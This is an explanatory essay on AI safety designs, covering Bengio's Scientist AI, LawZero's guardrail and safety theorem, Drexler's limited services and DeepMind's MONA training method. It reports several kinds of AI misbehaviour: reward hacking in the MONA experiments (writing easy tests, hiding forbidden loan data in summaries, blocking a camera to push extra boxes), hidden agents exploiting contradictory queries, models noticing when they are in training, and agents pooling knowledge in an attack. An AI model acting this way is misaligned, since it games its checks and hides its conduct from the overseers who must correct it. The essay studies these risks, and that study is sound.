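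The Scientist AI proposal rests on the argument that a system needs intelligence, affordances (ways to act on the world) and goals to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most of the danger. The design keeps the intelligence and restricts both affordances and goals, in case one restriction fails. To limit its affordances, Scientist AI can only output probabilities. To keep it from acquiring goals, training scores its predictions against a fixed set of data, so a prediction can't score better because of its effects on the world. It also keeps no memory between questions. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes this as an architectural bet that developers can turn growing ability into better explanations instead of open-ended agency.

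RLVR on single maths problems already has one of these features, since nothing that happens after the answer affects the reward. But it can also reinforce a habit of guessing about the grader. For the inference machine, each question has a single correct probability, so such habits are less likely to earn reward.

### How agency could return

People act on predictions, so even a system that only answers questions can affect the world. If training rewarded long-run accuracy, the system could score well by making the world more predictable. This is why Bengio and colleagues want to train on fixed data. Predictions can also be self-fulfilling. A forecast that a bank will fail may cause customers to withdraw their money, while a forecast that it will survive may reassure them. Either forecast could prove accurate, so the system's choice between them could determine whether the bank fails. To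 avoid this, a user can ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer.

A question whose condition is contradictory creates a different problem. The probability of Y given X is the probability of both divided by the probability of X. If X is impossible, this is zero divided by zero, so training does not constrain the answer. A hidden agent could exploit this, so the design rejects such questions. The preference for simple theories should also make hidden agents less likely. If a theory needs 10 extra bits to describe such an agent, its prior probability falls by a factor of 1,024. Bengio and colleagues say the threat of hidden agents needs more research.

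A user could also turn the system into an agent with a short program. The program would repeatedly query the system about what someone with a certain goal would do next, carry out the answer, and add the result to the next query. Bengio and colleagues accept this and propose using another copy of Scientist AI as a guardrail that blocks answers likely to cause harm. Someone who controls the whole system could remove the guardrail, and Bengio and colleagues say that technical measures must be combined with laws and international agreements.

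Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero to build the system. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example of how the guardrail would work. A user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin, and the system privately estimates a 55% chance that they would. It then estimates and compares the chances of serious harm if it tells the user and if it does not. If it estimates a 30% chance of harm from answering, it withholds the answer.

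The guardrail gives less protection when someone searches through many plans. If it wrongly approves one in every 10,000 harmful plans, a search that includes a million harmful plans would find about 100 that pass. The search might rank these plans highly if harmful shortcuts work well. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the plan most likely to succeed resembles maximising a reward and could exploit loopholes in the safety rules. Yudkowsky's objection therefore still applies when users ask for plans, even if every prediction is honest.

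### A safety proof and what it assumes

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) formalises part of the proposal. Its main requirement is "consequence-invariance", meaning that training never favours a predictor because of the effects of its predictions.

In one example from the paper, a number moves up or down by one at each step. The chance of moving up equals the system's prediction, provided that prediction is between 1/4 and 3/4, so every prediction in that range is accurate. A system with a hidden goal of getting the number to +5 could predict 3/4 whenever the number was below 5 and 1/4 whenever it was above.

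A consequence-invariant predictor can't do this. Up and down are interchangeable in the example, so its predicted chance of moving up from −3 must equal its predicted chance of moving down from +3. The system that steers towards +5 violates this condition, since it predicts 3/4 for the first and 1/4 for the second. However, a system that steers towards 0 satisfies the condition, so consequence invariance doesn't prevent all steering, even in this simple case.

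The central theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ R × C

If all the predictors that training could start from are grouped by their score on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that both numbers are small but doesn't measure them.

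The argument for a small R is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors, which are very unlikely to occur by chance. The argument for a small C is that training never rewards harmful consequences. But people who worry about hidden goals expect C to be large, because they think training favours internal planners that are useful for other reasons. Hubinger and colleagues argued that predicting humans is one such reason, and Scientist AI would have to predict humans very well. C could be larger still if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that solving hard problems requires steering towards outcomes.

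Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden planner would either appear in the system's written explanations or have to maintain a pattern of errors that training penalises. They accept that the system might hold beliefs it can't express in words, so this reply is incomplete.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that its argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes, or larger agentic systems built on the predictor.

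### What LawZero has built so far

LawZero has money and a detailed theory but hasn't yet shown a working system. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists and plans to demonstrate its first products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail for other companies' models. LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million in September 2026. NVIDIA has donated computing power to train and evaluate core components.

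None of the papers on LawZero's research page reports results from a trained Scientist AI, so we have no evidence yet about how well the design would do science. The design also depends on a program that labels each piece of text, before training, as an established fact or as something that somebody said. The 2026 safety paper lists requirements for this program but doesn't supply a complete algorithm.

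In the LawZero paper *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) disturbed the internal activity of eight existing language models, with 8 to 36 billion weights, while the models processed one sentence of a text. All eight could easily identify the disturbed sentence, often with perfect accuracy. The disturbances included dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network and which some developers use during training. After seeing examples, most of the models could also learn to distinguish dropout from random noise.

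A model might therefore be able to notice that it is in training even if the text contains no clue. During pretraining, the Olmo models developed the ability to detect disturbances, so this ability doesn't require reinforcement learning. This matters for LawZero because its 2025 proposal would build an early guardrail by fine-tuning an existing language model. That guardrail would inherit abilities and habits from human text that the full design is supposed to avoid.

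### Many limited services

K. Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* argues that a collection of AI services, rather than a single powerful agent, could do everything people want from a superintelligent system. Each service would do a particular job, such as translating a book or designing a circuit, with limited resources and time. AlphaFold and AlphaProof are existing systems of roughly this kind.

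Under this approach, services can pursue goals, provided each goal ends when the job is done. AI can also speed up AI research. One service might propose a new network design, another train it, and others test it, without any system trying to improve itself.

Drexler's proposal needs no new theory of prediction, so developers can use it now. Its weakness is that separate services may not stay separate. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face each had a limited task and budget, but they pooled what they knew. Developers therefore also need to limit communication between services. The approach is harder to use on wide-ranging problems, because somebody has to divide the work and combine the results. If a general agent divides the work, it has a goal that covers all the services.

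### Rewarding foresight instead of results

In 2025 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (MONA), a way to train systems that act over many steps. Ordinary outcome-based training rewards an early action for whatever happens later, while MONA rewards it only for its immediate result and for an overseer's judgement, made at the time, of how useful the action is likely to be. The system doesn't need to plan ahead, because the overseer does so when scoring each step.

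The researchers tested MONA in three settings. In one, a language model writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and is rewarded if the program passes. Suppose the program always passes easy tests but passes thorough ones only 60% of the time. Ordinary training then favours easy tests, because their average reward is 1 instead of 0.6. Under MONA, an overseer might score the easy tests 0.2 and the thorough ones 0.9 before the model writes any program, so the model learns to write thorough tests.

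In the experiment, ordinary training led the model to write tests that were easy to pass. Its measured reward rose while its programs got worse on separate tests. MONA prevented this, and the programs improved.

In the second setting, a model summarises a loan application and then makes a decision from the summary. It isn't supposed to use certain information about the applicant, but that information helps it earn reward. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the information in its summary. MONA removed the incentive to do this by scoring the summary separately from the decision.

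The third setting is a small grid where an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The agent is supposed to push in only one, and a camera ends the task when it detects a box going in. Agents with ordinary training learned to block the camera with a box and then push in more boxes. MONA agents pushed in one box and stopped, because blocking the camera brought no immediate reward and the overseer saw no value in it.

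MONA agents earned less of the measured reward in these settings because the ordinarily trained agents earned their extra reward by cheating. But MONA can also miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Ordinary training can reward a strange move that turns out to win, whereas MONA rewards it only if the overseer sees its value in advance. This could be a serious limitation in science, where good ideas often look unpromising at first. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. If the overseer bases its approval on later results, those results influence training again, and cheating over multiple steps may return.

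### Whether agents would learn more

Gwern argued in the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents act faster than tools because they don't wait for people, and learn better because they can choose what to look at, what to calculate next and which experiments to run.

Choosing each experiment based on earlier results can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the lowest of 1,024 drug concentrations that kills a bacterium. Testing concentrations in random order would take about 683 tests on average, while always testing the middle of the remaining range would take only 10.

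But a simple rule can make those choices without a lasting goal, and it stops when it has the answer. Bengio and colleagues propose a similar system for science. It would simulate the possible results of an experiment under each theory, estimate how much the result would reduce uncertainty, and suggest the most informative experiments for people to carry out.

Gwern's argument is more convincing for long projects. Building a new measuring instrument may provide no information about a drug today but improve every later experiment. A rule based only on the next result would never select that project. A person could decide to build the instrument, or a MONA overseer could approve it, but both options depend on human foresight or a good substitute for it.

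Competitors may also prefer agents even if tools are safer. Bengio and colleagues agree that competition between companies and between countries favours more autonomous systems, and see global coordination as the only solution. They hope countries will find it easier to agree on limits if safer systems can supply many of the same benefits. A guardrail could also be useful to companies that keep building agents.

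Bengio's *Introducing LawZero* describes an aim to use Scientist AI as a foundation for safe agents, and LawZero says its current research includes agentic extensions. A predictor without goals may therefore become part of a system that has goals.

### A drug programme in five steps

LawZero (2025) names drug discovery as one use for Scientist AI. Suppose a team wants a new antibiotic against a resistant bacterium. A general agent could run the whole project, or the team could divide it into five steps.

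| Step | Goal kept over time? | Who or what could hold the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Predict what a molecule will do | No | Nobody needs to |
| Propose new molecules | No, only for one request | The chemist who writes the request |
| Choose the next experiment | Not for a single round | A fixed formula, within a budget that people set |
| Run the experiment | Only until the procedure ends | A fixed procedure, with a technician for faults |
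| Revise the programme | Yes | The team's leaders |

A prediction program estimates the chance that each molecule will kill the bacterium and the chance that it will harm human cells, and its task ends when it gives those numbers. A program like ether0 can then propose molecules with the properties the chemist asked for. It could also propose a poison, so the team needs a safety check before making anything.

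A formula can select the next experiment by calculating how much each option is expected to reduce uncertainty. Suppose the team has two equally likely theories about how its best molecule works. In experiment 1, the molecule kills a mutant strain 90% of the time if theory A is true and 10% of the time if theory B is true. Either result would leave one theory at 90% and the other at 10%, which removes about 0.53 bits of the original 1 bit of uncertainty. In experiment 2, the chances are 60% and 50%, so the result would remove only about 0.007 bits on average. The formula selects experiment 1 without any plan for the rest of the project. People still have to consider the cost and danger of each experiment, which the formula doesn't include.

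A robot can run the experiment by following written instructions. It may need to keep a sample at 37°C, which is a kind of goal, but one that ends when the procedure does. The instructions can also include repeating a contaminated test once and then calling a technician.

Revising the programme, by contrast, requires somebody to keep the goal in mind throughout. If nine of the ten best molecules damage the liver, the team must decide whether to alter them, attack the bacterium in another way or give up. That decision depends on months of results and on what the team is trying to achieve. People have a good reason to keep this job for now, since the models in Epoch's tests often missed the most important findings.

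Human control needn't slow the work much. If a robot completes one round of experiments a day and each review takes another day, reviewing every round doubles the time, while reviewing after every 20 rounds adds only 5%. But the formula then selects 20 rounds of experiments without human approval, so the team must decide beforehand which molecules and procedures are off limits.
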